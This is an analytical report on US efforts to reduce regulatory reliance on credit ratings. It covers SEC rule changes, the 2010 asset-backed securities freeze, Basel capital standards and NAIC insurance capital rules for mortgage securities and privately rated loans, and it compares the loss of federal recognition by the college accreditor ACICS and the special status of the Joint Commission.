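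The change removed the outside check, along with a cap of 3% on a fund's holdings of second-tier securities. Funds must now rely on their own judgement, and SEC inspectors had earlier found worrying variation in how well they exercised it. Funds also earn more on weaker securities. Managers still watch ratings. The SEC expected them to monitor downgrades "as a practical matter", and the new rule lists a downgrade as an example of the events funds must test for. Mollengarden suspects that managers who worry about inspections now rely on ratings even more, because the new standard is so vague. This is plausible, but Mollengarden offers no data on what the funds did.

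Other SEC rules were easier to rewrite. Companies with investment-grade debt could use a quicker form to register new bonds. The SEC (2011) replaced this requirement with other tests, such as whether a company had already sold a large amount of debt. The new tests measure how well investors know a company rather than its creditworthiness, but familiarity was arguably the better reason to allow a quicker form.

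Regulation M stops firms that are selling a new security from buying it in the market at the same time, which could prop up its price. The rule used to exempt debt rated investment grade. Since 2023 the exemption for ordinary bonds has required a chance of default below 0.055% over the next year, as estimated by a credit risk model from the company's debts and the market value of its shares. An SEC commissioner called this change the agency's final step under section 939A, which Congress passed in 2010 with a one-year deadline. The underwriter has to run or buy a model, and such models work poorly for companies whose shares do not trade. Moody's sells one of the best-known models, so some underwriters may now pay a Moody's business for a default estimate that replaces a Moody's rating.

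### The market that stopped in July 2010

Section 939G of Dodd-Frank was meant to hold rating agencies accountable for their mistakes. A company selling securities to the public files a registration statement, and an expert whose opinion appears in it, such as an accountant, can be liable to investors for a negligent error. An SEC rule had exempted recognised rating agencies, so investors had to prove at least recklessness. Section 939G ended the exemption on 22 July 2010, the day after President Obama signed the act. But Congress kept the requirement that an expert consent in writing before a registration statement can name it. Parsont (2012) explains in *NRSRO Nullification* that the agencies could therefore avoid the new liability by refusing consent. In the week before the change took effect, they announced that they would refuse.

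The market for ordinary corporate bonds continued because issuers did not have to mention a rating in the prospectus. But the sale of asset-backed securities, which pay investors out of a pool of loans such as car loans, usually depended on a particular rating, and an SEC rule required the prospectus to disclose any such condition. Issuers of these securities therefore had to include the rating but could not get the agency consent they needed to do so.

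In July 2010 Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, reportedly pulled a sale of securities backed by car loans after S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew their ratings from offering documents (Asset Securitization Report, *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*). On 22 July SEC staff sent Ford a six-month no-action letter covering issuers that left the ratings out of the prospectus, and the sale went ahead. In November the staff extended the relief "pending further notice" in a second letter, *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010). They reasoned that the agencies still refused to consent to the use of their ratings, and that without relief no asset-backed security could be sold with the protections of registration.

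Martha Coakley, then the Massachusetts Attorney General, urged the SEC to enforce its disclosure rule. She also argued, according to Jim Hamilton's blog (2011), that the SEC could have recognised new agencies willing to accept liability. That would hardly have saved Ford's sale, since new agencies take time to build up staff and many investors' guidelines call for ratings from the established agencies. Her criticism applies better to the following years, when the SEC had time to act. In Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022), ten organisations and individuals asked the SEC to end the relief. It was still in effect in April 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

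Section 939A could not have prevented the freeze, because the agencies' power in this market came from investors' demand for ratings combined with a disclosure rule. Congress had assumed that firms with a valuable official status would accept a heavier duty along with it. The agencies refused the duty but kept their status, and the regulator gave way within a day because the alternative was a closed market.

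### The Basel Committee drops ratings, then restores them

Banks in most countries follow capital standards set by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors. HousingWire reported that section 939A delayed American adoption of the Committee's 2009 standards for securitisations in banks' trading books, because those standards used ratings. In December 2014 the Committee proposed removing ratings from its standard method for credit risk. The risk weight on a loan to a company would have ranged from 60% to 300%, depending on the borrower's revenue and leverage. The risk weight on a loan to a bank would have depended on the borrowing bank's capital and its share of bad loans. The Committee wanted measures that were simple and available in every country.

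A year later the Committee restored ratings for loans to banks and companies, but "in a non-mechanistic manner". Respondents had argued that removing ratings altogether was unnecessary and undesirable. They had a point, since two ratios cannot distinguish a water company with steady customers from a mining company with the same revenue and debt. A bank starts from the risk weight for the borrower's rating and must then examine the borrower itself. If it finds more risk than the rating implies, it must use a higher weight, but it may never use a lower one. This kept the kind of outside check that the SEC had given up for money market funds three months earlier.

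The Basel Committee provided a method for countries that do not allow ratings in their rules, chiefly the United States. Under its final standards of 2017, banks in those countries apply a risk weight of 65% to large listed companies that they judge investment grade and 100% to most others. Banks elsewhere use five classes for rated companies, with weights from 20% to 150%. European capital rules kept ratings throughout, and in 2013 the EU told its authorities to remove them only "where appropriate".

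### What happened to ratings afterwards

In a 2015 study, Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang compared corporate bond ratings from before and after Dodd-Frank. They found no sign that the act had made ratings more accurate. After it passed, the agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, meaning low grades for companies that did not default. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. The researchers took this as a sign that the agencies had become more protective of their reputations.

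The act changed several things at once, including the rating agencies' legal liability and the SEC's powers over them, so the study cannot isolate the effect of section 939A. Most federal agencies had not finished rewriting their rules in the years the study covers. Few companies defaulted during the recovery after 2010, so cautious ratings would have looked like false alarms even without the act, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove that effect. The study is still evidence against the idea that treating evaluators more strictly makes their judgments more informative.

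Reliance on ratings also survived outside federal regulations. Senator Al Franken had predicted in the debate on the bill that state laws, pension fund policies and private investors would go on using ratings whatever Congress did. State insurance regulators still use them for most bonds. The Federal Reserve went back to them in 2020, when it had to judge many companies within weeks for its emergency pandemic lending. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required an investment-grade rating from "major NRSROs". Section 939A may not have covered this requirement, because it was a term of a loan programme rather than a standing regulation.

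The issuer still chooses and pays the agency. Congress had asked the SEC to study a system that would assign agencies to structured deals at random, but SEC staff found that issuers could avoid it by hiring additional agencies of their choice. The SEC did not pursue the idea. S&P, Moody's and Fitch still earned 91% of the recognised agencies' revenue in 2024.

Parsont had worried instead that smaller agencies might leave and escape supervision altogether, since registration with the SEC is voluntary and Congress kept adding burdens to the NRSRO label while the rules no longer gave agencies a benefit for holding it. This hasn't happened on any large scale. There were ten registered agencies in 2012 and ten in March 2024. Egan-Jones even sought to extend its registration to asset-backed and government securities, at its clients' request according to Egan-Jones (2026), but the SEC turned it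 down in August 2026. The label evidently still has value, though much of that value may come from the insurance rules and private contracts that use it.

### Whether the removal worked

Mollengarden argues that section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act failed. Congress objected to excessive reliance on ratings, which implies that some reliance is sensible, but it banned every reference to them in the rules. Regulators had used ratings because the rating agencies had expertise that they lacked, and investors had used them because they were cheaper than doing the analysis. Section 939A changed neither fact, so regulators wrote vaguer rules that let everyone keep using ratings, at greater cost. The act was also inconsistent, because some of its sections assumed that investors like inflated ratings, while section 939A left the same investors to judge for themselves.

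Defenders of the removal can reply that Congress meant it only as a first step, and that 2018 was too early to judge it. Mollengarden answers that decisive evidence will never come, because nobody can separate the effect of ratings from everything else that goes into an investment. The same difficulty also weakens the claim that the removal did harm, which rests on the wording of the new rules and on managers' complaints about them.

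Removal has a better record if its aim was to stop a private firm's grade from settling a legal question, and this seems the fairer test. An American bank can no longer cut its capital requirement by finding an agency willing to award an AAA, so the regulatory licence has lost much of its value in the market where inflated ratings did the most damage. Removal worked there because regulators had a formula that could replace ratings entirely, and it worked in smaller cases where a capital figure or a record of past bond sales was enough. It changed little where regulators replaced ratings with a phrase describing credit quality, because someone still had to judge the borrower and the agencies were still the cheapest source of a judgement.

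The formula has also been disputed. A 2023 proposal would have doubled p to 1.0, raising the risk weight on the top tranche in the example from 20% to about 32% if nothing else changed. It failed after opposition from Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors. In March 2026 the regulators proposed to keep p at 0.5 and lower the floor to 15%, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). If nothing else changed, capital for the top tranche would fall from $1.5 million to $1.13 million. The proposal would also abolish the simpler method for smaller banks, so a bank without enough data for the formula would need a dollar of capital for every dollar held.

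Mayer Brown welcomed the lower floor as closer to the international standard. The floor would also let banks hold less capital against top tranches than the ratings rule of 2001 required. Under the formula, banks that want lower capital requirements have to lobby the regulator in a public consultation, whereas before they could hire a different rating agency. The Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize the rules on 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

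## Insurance regulators and credit ratings since 2009

Section 939A bound only federal agencies. US states regulate insurers, and their rules still use private ratings to set capital requirements for most of the bonds that insurers own. The states coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are their chief insurance regulators and whose staff assess insurers' investments. In 2009 the NAIC stopped using ratings for mortgage securities but kept them for most other bonds. It has since been trying to develop a way to challenge the ratings it still uses.

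### From a rating to a capital charge

Since 1994 the NAIC has calculated how much capital each insurer needs to protect its policyholders, based on the riskiness of its business and investments. Each bond has an NAIC designation from 1 (safest) to 6, which sets a percentage charge on the bond's book value, its value in the insurer's accounts. *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2020) lists the charges that applied in the years it covers.

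| Rating | NAIC designation | Charge for a life insurer | Charge for a property and casualty insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or better | 1 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| BBB | 2 | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| BB | 3 | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| B | 4 | 10% | 4.5% |
| CCC | 5 | 23% | 10% |
| Lower | 6 | 30% | 30% |

Under the NAIC's six rating categories, a life insurer needed $1.3 million of capital to hold $100 million of BBB bonds, and $4.6 million if the agencies cut the rating to BB. The NAIC replaced the six categories with 20 in 2021, according to the investment writer Larry Swedroe in *Market Knows Best*, but a higher rating still means a lower capital requirement.

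Credit analysts in the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office (SVO) can study a bond and assign it a designation. In 2004 the NAIC adopted the filing exemption, under which an insurer need not submit a bond to the SVO if a recognised agency currently rates the bond. The NAIC converts the agency's rating into the matching designation. Some securities don't qualify, such as those that expose the insurer to its own affiliates. Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026) describes the exemption as a labour-saving alternative to having the SVO assess every security. More than 152,000 securities got their designations through the exemption in 2024.

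The NAIC also did little to choose the agencies. Any agency registered with the SEC as an NRSRO could apply to join the NAIC's list, with no further test. *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) concedes on the NAIC's behalf that regulators were relying on the agencies "with no oversight". The SEC could not make up for this, because the 2006 act bars it from regulating the substance of ratings. The NAIC accepted a rating from whichever listed agency the borrower or insurer had hired. It therefore did not choose its supplier as an ordinary customer can, although its *Rating Agencies* (2024) describes the association as merely a customer that does not endorse any agency.

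### Modelled losses for mortgage securities

The financial crisis made this arrangement expensive for insurers. S&P downgraded more than 30% of structured securities in 2008 and half of them in 2009. Becker and colleagues estimate that the ratings rule would have made insurers' capital requirements for mortgage securities four times as high in 2009 as in 2008. Insurers were already losing money and would have struggled to raise more capital.

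The NAIC's official reason for dropping ratings was that they were flawed. At the end of 2009, it began buying loss estimates for residential mortgage securities from the bond manager PIMCO. A year later, it began buying estimates for commercial mortgage securities from the asset manager BlackRock. The reform excluded securities backed by the US government because they already carried no capital charge.

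The modelling firm estimates the share of principal that investors in a security will lose. Subtracting that share from the face value gives the "intrinsic price", so a security with an expected loss of 12% has an intrinsic price of 88 cents on the dollar. The NAIC then compares this price with the insurer's book value. For a life insurer, the security gets designation 1 if its book value exceeds the intrinsic price by less than 0.85% of book value. Designation 2 applies up to 2.95%, designation 3 up to 7.3% and designation 4 up to 16.5%. A security with no expected loss gets designation 1 automatically.

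The table shows this for three life insurers that carry the same security at different values. The security has a face value of $100 million and an expected loss of 12%, and we assume that the agencies have cut its rating to CCC.

| Book value | Gap above the intrinsic price | New designation | Capital under the ratings rule | Capital under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 12% | 4 | $23.0 million | $10.0 million |
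| $90 million | 2.2% | 2 | $20.7 million | $1.17 million |
| $85 million | None | 1 | $19.55 million | $0.34 million |

One argument for the lower figures is that an insurer that has written the security down from $100 million to $90 million has already taken $10 million out of its capital, so a full charge would partly count the same loss twice. But capital is supposed to cover losses that are worse than expected. If investors lose 25% of the principal instead of 12%, the insurer with a book value of $90 million loses another $15 million. It has set aside $1.17 million for that loss, whereas the ratings rule would have required enough to cover it.

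### What insurers did with the relief

Becker and colleagues studied American insurers' bond holdings and trades from 2005 to 2015, together with the PIMCO and BlackRock estimates. They calculate that by 2010 the reform had cut required capital by more than $18 billion compared with the ratings rule. In 2015 the requirement for mortgage securities was about 92% lower than it would have been under ratings, and lower even than the requirement for insurers' other bonds, which had much better ratings. These savings are measured against the agencies' ratings, so they overstate the shortfall in capital if the agencies had become too harsh after 2008.

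Insurers' mortgage holdings became much riskier. Junk-rated securities averaged 2.6% of these holdings from 2005 to 2008. Downgrades raised the share to 22% in 2009, and it reached 34% by 2015. Junk-rated securities stayed at about 5% of insurers' other bonds throughout. By 2015 mortgage securities were 8% of insurers' bonds but 40% of their junk bonds. Part of the rise after 2009 could have happened without any decision by insurers, if borrowers repaid the better mortgages sooner.

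The evidence on sales is therefore more useful. Before the reform, insurers tended to sell bonds when a downgrade raised their capital charge. Afterwards they did this much less with mortgage securities, but continued to do it with other bonds. When a mortgage security fell from BBB to BB, life insurers were about 2.2 percentage points less likely to sell some of it in the following year than they had been before the reform. On average, insurers sold some of a holding about 13% of the time.

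Becker and colleagues also used the new rule's cutoffs, where a tiny difference in the gap between book value and intrinsic price produces a much higher charge. Life insurers were 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell a security just above a cutoff than one just below it. These securities are otherwise very similar, so this is good evidence that the charge itself affects what insurers hold. Property and casualty insurers responded at only one of the five cutoffs.

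The relief also applied to new securities. After the reform, insurers' share of newly issued junk-rated mortgage securities rose 4.6 percentage points more than their share of other new mortgage securities. Life insurers accounted for the entire difference. Issuers sold few junk-rated mortgage securities in those years, so the effect on insurers' overall risk was modest.

One defence of the NAIC is that the ratings rule would have forced insurers to sell mortgage securities into a collapsing market. Becker and colleagues accept that avoiding such sales may have been a motive, but point out that temporary relief for existing holdings would have been enough. They also found that the insurers that gained were much larger, averaging $10 billion in assets against $1.7 billion for the rest, and more often sold life insurance. They think this is consistent with industry influence, though it doesn't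 prove it.

### Another private firm, chosen differently

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) still relies on a private firm's loss estimates for mortgage securities, but it now picks and pays the firm itself. Every insurer uses the same estimate, and neither the bank that arranges a security nor the insurer that buys it can shop for a better one. The NAIC can also replace the firm, and by 2016 BlackRock had taken over the estimates for residential securities from PIMCO.

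PIMCO and BlackRock could have had their own conflict of interest, since both invest in bonds. Becker and colleagues looked for a link between the firms' estimates and their holdings and trades, and found nothing unusual. The firms' intrinsic prices averaged 86 cents on the dollar, compared with market prices of 81 cents, partly because the estimates left out lost interest. Market prices also include a reward for bearing risk, so the gap isn't clear evidence that the firms were lenient.

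Most of the capital relief came from the NAIC's own formula, which sets the capital charge at roughly the expected loss that an insurer hasn't yet written off. The NAIC could have required an additional cushion using the same estimates. Replacing the rating agencies solved the problem of evaluator shopping, but the insurers' regulators then wrote a lenient rule themselves.

### Private ratings for private credit

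The NAIC kept the filing exemption for most other bonds, and insurers then shifted investments towards private credit, loans that investment funds, insurers and other non-bank lenders negotiate directly with borrowers. Many of these loans have only a private letter rating, which the agency shows to the borrower and selected investors. The NAIC now generally requires insurers to send the SVO the agency's written reasoning along with the rating, but private ratings are used to set capital requirements just as public ones are.

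Private credit funds rarely get ratings for individual loans, according to *Financial Times* articles that the European agency Scope Ratings (2026) submitted to the EU's markets regulator. Insurers do, because an unrated loan gets designation 6 unless they pay the SVO to assess it. This is close to a pure case of Partnoy's regulatory licence, since much of the demand for the rating comes from the capital rule. Insurers say they keep the ratings private because borrowers' information is sensitive.

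NAIC staff could test these ratings because the SVO had continued to assess some securities itself. They compared designations based on private ratings in 2023 with the SVO's own. The private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as BBB to BBB+. The gap was 3 notches at the smaller agencies and 1.9 at the larger ones. On the older six-step scale, a 3-notch increase could move a loan from BB to BBB and cut a life insurer's capital charge from 4.6% to 1.3%. The staff also followed 109 securities that moved from an SVO designation to a private rating that year. Of these, 80% rose and 4% fell.

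In May 2025 Fitch cited the comparison in a report critical of smaller competitors, and one of them, KBRA, called the comparison "statistically unsound". The NAIC took the study off its website that month for "further editorial work". KBRA's criticism has some merit. An insurer has most reason to buy a second opinion when it thinks the SVO has been too harsh, so most of those 109 securities would probably have received higher ratings even if the agencies were accurate. The SVO could also be stricter than necessary.

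Later losses are a better test of the ratings. Swedroe, in *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks*, summarises a June 2026 study in which Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi examined the bonds of 650 life insurers from 2018 to 2025. Over that period, insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion to $481 billion. Among bonds with the same rating, insurers were about twice as likely to write down a privately rated bond within a year as a publicly rated one. The researchers estimate that private ratings understate risk by 2.5 to 3.3 notches, which is close to what the NAIC staff had found by a different method. Write-downs are an imperfect measure because insurers decide on them themselves, although auditors review them. But an insurer that wanted to hide weak loans would record too few write-downs, which would make the gap look smaller.

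Lowering private ratings by two notches would have raised life insurers' required capital by an average of $4.5 billion a year from 2021 to 2025. Absolute Strategy Research, a consultancy, estimated that insurers would need $30 billion to $35 billion more capital to keep their present buffers above the minimum if their private ratings matched the SVO's view.

Much of the criticism concerns Egan-Jones, which issued more than 3,600 ratings in 2024 with about 20 analysts. Bermuda's insurance regulator removed the firm from its list of recognised agencies in January 2026. Egan-Jones replies that far fewer of its privately rated borrowers have defaulted than its ratings implied, and that it is independent because it is mostly investors who pay for its ratings. The second argument is weak when the investors are insurers, which, like banks, gain from generous ratings.

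### The power to overrule a rating

In August 2024 the NAIC adopted an amendment that lets the SVO challenge a rating used under the filing exemption. KBRA noted in June 2026 that the NAIC had delayed the start planned for January 2026. The power was operational by August of that year, according to the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026).

Sonnichsen and colleagues describe how state regulators can challenge a rating. A regulator or SVO analyst identifies a rating that looks unreasonable, and an SVO committee decides whether to open a review. Insurers holding the security then have 45 days to send information and can ask for 45 more. After a full analysis, the committee may seek to remove the rating only if its own assessment differs by at least three notches. A group of state regulators hears the SVO, the insurer and, if the insurer wishes, the rating agency, and then votes. If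 the regulators agree with the SVO, insurers can no longer use the rating to calculate their required capital.

This returns the final decision to public officials, but only in unusual cases. The three-notch threshold is as large as the average gap that NAIC staff found at the smaller agencies, so much ordinary rating inflation would remain after a review. An insurer that loses can still use another recognised agency's rating if the security has one, which leaves some room for evaluator shopping. The NAIC will publish only anonymous summaries, so outsiders won't learn which agency's ratings it repeatedly rejects. The SVO can re-examine only a small part of 152,000 securities. Sonnichsen and colleagues expect regulators to use the power only in "the most egregious circumstances".

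British regulators ask more of the insurers themselves. Gareth Truran, who heads insurance supervision at the Bank of England, said in April 2026 that a private rating may inform an insurer's own internal rating but may not replace it.

### The dispute in late 2026

The NAIC also wants to check the agencies as a whole, and in June 2025 it hired a private accountancy firm, PwC, to help design a procedure. Under PwC's May 2026 draft, the procedure would compare agencies' ratings and past performance, focus on the areas where insurers have the most at stake, and examine individual ratings where the figures looked suspicious. State regulators would decide how to respond to the results, from closer monitoring to dropping an agency.

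Insurers and agencies sent about 90 pages of comments (Hilton, 2026, *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan*). The life insurers' trade association supported the idea but said that the NAIC had not yet settled what would trigger action against an agency. Fitch wanted the NAIC to judge agencies by historical defaults and rating changes. KBRA and S&P warned that agencies might copy one another if the NAIC treated disagreement as a fault. The worry is reasonable, since a careful agency may disagree because it has noticed something the others missed. Fitch's proposal avoids this problem but works poorly for new kinds of loans with hardly any record of defaults.

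The Pinpoint Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argued that the plan would give the NAIC "unchecked discretion" and intrude on the SEC's authority over rating agencies. Jake Garn, the Utah regulator who chairs the working group, answered that the NAIC would not tell agencies how to rate and only wanted to be a better-informed user of ratings. His answer seems right but incomplete. A regulator that may choose whether to use a rating may also assess its quality, but an agency dropped from the list could lose much of its business with insurers, so the NAIC's decision would affect the agency almost as much as regulation would.

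Closer review also requires insurers to give the NAIC more confidential documents, and Pinpoint cited a recent cyberattack as a reason for caution. Recamara (2026) reports in *NAIC extends private-rating deadlines as it recovers from June ShinyHunters breach* that the attack hit the system that assigns designations and disrupted insurers' financial reporting across the industry. The NAIC extended its deadlines for filing private ratings because of the outage, which began on 17 June.

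The NAIC still uses credit ratings to set capital charges for collateralised loan obligations, which are securities backed by pools of company loans, but it has changed the charges. From the end of 2026, according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026), life insurers face an extra charge of 11.77 percentage points on some thin tranches rated at the bottom of investment grade or lower. A thin tranche can lose everything once losses reach it, a risk that a letter grade doesn't reflect. The extra charge reduces what insurers gain from a generous rating.

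The working group issued a revised draft of the PwC procedure on 1 October and aimed to adopt it before the end of 2026. Mayer Brown reports that the agencies already on the list would then keep provisional acceptance for 36 months if they agreed to supply data and their latest SEC examinations had found no serious problems. The NAIC would therefore still depend partly on SEC examinations during that period.

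## A college accreditor and a hospital accreditor that lost their federal status

In 2016 the U.S. Department of Education stopped recognising the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), and about 250 colleges had to find another accreditor or lose most of their income. In 2008 Congress repealed the special legal status of the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, but no hospital had to switch accreditors. Both times the government changed one evaluator's status and kept the rules that relied on evaluators.

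### Why a college needs a recognised accreditor

Many American students pay for college with federal grants and loans under Title IV of the Higher Education Act. A college can take this money only if it is accredited by an agency that the Secretary of Education recognises. The college also needs state authorisation, and the Department of Education enforces the rules on aid money, but the accreditor judges academic quality.

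The department can do little of that job itself. By law it may not set criteria for the standards of student achievement that accreditors apply (U.S. Department of Education, *Education Department Establishes Enhanced Federal Aid Participation Requirements for ACICS-accredited Colleges*). Some accreditors therefore set low thresholds, and others only review thresholds that the colleges choose. An advisory committee examines each accreditor at least every five years, but mainly to see whether it has standards in the required areas and applies them consistently.

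Accreditation carries more legal weight than a credit rating usually did. A bank could still hold an unrated bond if it had enough capital, but a college without accreditation gets no federal aid. Federal money is the main source of revenue for most for-profit colleges, according to Fortune's *This Watchdog of For-Profit Colleges Is in Danger of Getting Shut Down* (2016).

### The colleges that ran ACICS

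ACICS dates from 1912 and first won federal recognition in 1956. Its members, mostly for-profit colleges, funded its work through fees. Fifteen unpaid commissioners decided which colleges to accredit. ProPublica's *Who's Regulating For-Profit Schools* found that two-thirds of the commissioners since 2010 were executives of for-profit colleges while they served. A third of the commissioners worked at colleges that were facing lawsuits, investigations or closer federal scrutiny. According to Higher Ed Dive, ACICS replied that commissioners had to withdraw from cases involving their own colleges. That rule did not remove the commissioners' shared interest in undemanding standards.

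Neither member fees nor thin staffing sets ACICS apart from accreditors that kept their recognition. Accreditors are generally funded by dues from the colleges they oversee, and in 2013 they had 391 employees for nearly 7,000 campuses, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

ACICS stands out for the colleges it approved. Corinthian Colleges was a large for-profit chain that collapsed in 2015 after the department and California's attorney general found that it had falsified its graduates' job placement rates. Miller (2016), in *ACICS Must Go*, a report for the same think tank, reviewed ACICS's public decisions. ACICS renewed the accreditation of several Corinthian campuses in 2013. In November 2014, about five months after the department began the process that forced the company to wind down, ACICS put two Corinthian campuses on its "honor roll". None of the chain's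 59 campuses lost ACICS accreditation, according to Ithaka S+R's *The Problems of Accreditation of For-Profit Institutions*. ACICS's former director, Albert Gray, told senators that ACICS had found no evidence that Corinthian lied to students.

Miller counted 17 colleges or companies with ACICS accreditation that had faced state or federal investigations, lawsuits or settlements. They received $5.7 billion in federal aid over three years, 52% of the total for ACICS colleges. Campuses of 12 of them appeared on the honor roll 90 times between 2010 and 2015. Most of these cases ended without any finding or admission of fault, and Miller was arguing for ACICS to lose its recognition, so the count overstates the proven misconduct. Still, ACICS kept praising colleges while prosecutors investigated them, either because it didn't know about the investigations or because they didn't concern it.

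The government had also kept some oversight of its own. The department caused Corinthian's collapse by delaying its aid payments for 21 days after the company refused to hand over job placement data. Officials could act on money and fraud without ACICS, although they could not judge the teaching.

### Three decisions in six years

The department knew of problems well before Corinthian failed. In 2011 it renewed ACICS's recognition but required a report on 14 criteria, and in 2013 it accepted the report and gave ACICS three more years. When its recognition came up for renewal in 2016, Ben Miller told Fortune that only the fear that ACICS was "too big to fail" was protecting it.

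The U.S. Department of Education handled the removal of ACICS badly. *The Department's Recognition of the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools* (2021), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General, describes what happened. In March 2016 political officials under Secretary John King had the department's accreditation staff send ACICS a long set of extra questions. The staff's director warned that nobody would have time to read all the answers before the advisory committee met in June, but the officials went ahead. The staff found that ACICS failed 21 criteria, the committee voted 10 to 3 against it, and King ended its recognition on 12 December 2016.

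In March 2018 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law by ignoring the answers to extra questions it had asked, and sent the case back. The director told the inspector general that the staff would have reached the same conclusions without those questions.

In April 2018 Betsy DeVos, who was by then Secretary, restored ACICS's recognition as of the day King had ended it. ACICS had also applied as a new accreditor, and staff had found in a draft report that it failed 57 of 93 criteria, but DeVos's order ended that review. One senior official then looked at the evidence again, without the staff or the committee, and found that ACICS met 19 of the 21 criteria it had failed in 2016. DeVos renewed its recognition that November on condition that it meet the other two.

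New evidence explains some of that reversal. Politics may explain some too, and Senate Democrats had objected that the official likely to decide was a former for-profit college lobbyist. But the Office of Inspector General checked six of the 2018 findings and judged that the cited evidence supported them. It also found that the department's guidelines never specified how much evidence was enough. Without such a standard, two officials could read much the same file and reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

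ACICS never recovered. Most of its colleges had left and no longer paid it fees. Since 2016 its revenue had fallen by 88% and its expenses by only 72%, according to the U.S. Department of Education (2021). ACICS blamed its poor finances on the department's own earlier decision, with some justification. In February 2020 USA Today reported that it could find no students or faculty at Reagan National University, which ACICS had accredited. The department's staff opened an inquiry, and in June 2021 another senior official ended ACICS's recognition again. One of the grounds was that ACICS had failed to show that three of its inspectors had received the required training, a failure ACICS considered a matter of paperwork.

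An appeal suspended that decision for 14 months. Deputy Secretary Cindy Marten made it final on 19 August 2022, and ACICS called it "deeply flawed" in a statement (2022). ACICS had 27 colleges left with 3,800 students, according to Ferguson (2022). In 2016 it had overseen 237 colleges with about 361,000 students.

### What became of the colleges

When an accreditor loses recognition, its colleges can keep receiving federal aid for up to 18 months while they look for a new accreditor. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2016 that about 900 college locations with about 600,000 students might lose their aid, many more than the department had counted. Officials thought that only five or six of the 37 recognised accreditors could realistically take these colleges.

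During the 18 months, the department took on some of the accreditor's work. It gave colleges ten days to accept new terms and 30 days to submit plans for students to finish their courses elsewhere. Colleges also had to keep meeting the requirements ACICS used to enforce. A college with no application pending with another accreditor after 180 days would get no aid for new students. Most colleges moved quickly, and some months after the decision only seven seemed at immediate risk of losing aid, according to the Center for American Progress' *What's Up With ACICS Colleges*.

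The same group counted again when the 18 months ran out in June 2018. By then 111 colleges had a new accreditor, 61 had closed and 85 had found nobody to approve them. Those 85 had just under 111,000 students and had received $772 million of federal aid in 2016–17. DeVos's order, issued two months before the deadline, let them keep their federal aid.

The Center for American Progress presented these 85 as colleges that only ACICS would accredit. This slightly overstates the case, because 72 of them had reached the last stage of another accreditor's review and were still waiting or appealing. In some cases, though, the new accreditor had found serious faults. One accreditor, ACCET, accepted 3 of the 44 ACICS colleges that applied to it. When it rejected Virginia College, it reported that 31 of the 33 campuses failed its minimum standards for graduation or job placement. The college's owner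 replied that the review had covered fewer than half of its campuses. The owner's colleges enrolled 45% of the students at the 85.

Other accreditors approved a far larger share of their applicants. The Accrediting Commission of Career Schools and Colleges (ACCSC) approved about half, and a health education accreditor approved 31 of 34. These rates can't show which accreditors were lenient, since the health colleges may have been better. But the search for a new accreditor put every college ACICS had passed through a second examination, and many had trouble with it.

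*On to the Next*, by Robinson and Klebs, published by the think tank Third Way, followed 269 former ACICS colleges to 2022. By then 118 had closed or lost federal aid, and 52 had moved to ACCSC. Of the 41 colleges that moved to ACCSC and had usable data, nearly 60% gave the typical student no financial return, based on a comparison of earnings with those of high school graduates in the same state. Robinson and Klebs conclude that weak colleges moved from one lax accreditor to another. The data fit this, but the report does not compare these colleges with similar ones that were never with ACICS. Some of the closures were also unrelated to ACICS losing its status. The 61 closures counted in 2018 include ITT Technical Institute, another big chain accredited by ACICS, whose failure Higher Ed Dive says had nothing to do with that loss.

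ACICS's status affected more than student aid. Many states require accreditation from a recognised agency before a college may operate, so some colleges could have lost their state authorisation at once, and with it their federal aid, regardless of the 18-month rule. Some states acted to prevent this. Immigration rules had no grace period in 2022. According to the law firm Goldblum & Pollins' *ACICS Loss of Recognition as Accreditor May Affect Certain F-1 Students* (2022), degrees awarded from the day of the decision by colleges with only ACICS accreditation no longer counted as accredited. This could hurt foreign graduates who wanted to extend a work permit, while their classmates kept their student loans.

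### The accreditor that Congress named

Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, pays only hospitals that meet a set of safety and quality conditions. A hospital can get a free inspection from its state's health agency, or it can pay a private accreditor whose accreditation the government accepts as proof of compliance. When Congress created Medicare in 1965, the law named the body now called the Joint Commission as such an accreditor. In the mid-2000s, about 83% of the country's 4,020 hospitals chose accreditation, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General, and the Commission accredited nearly all of those that did.

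The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, approved other accreditors and could put them on probation. It had no such power over the Joint Commission, because the Commission's authority came directly from the statute. CMS could still check the Commission's work by having state agencies reinspect a sample of accredited hospitals each year and comparing the results.

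The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, used these comparisons in *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004). Its sample had 500 hospitals that the Commission inspected between 2000 and 2002. The Commission had failed to flag 78% of the hospitals where state inspectors later found serious deficiencies, according to AAPC, a trade publisher. It missed 169 of 241 deficiencies, and about half of those concerned the building, including fire safety. CMS counted a deficiency as missed only if it had probably existed when the Commission visited.

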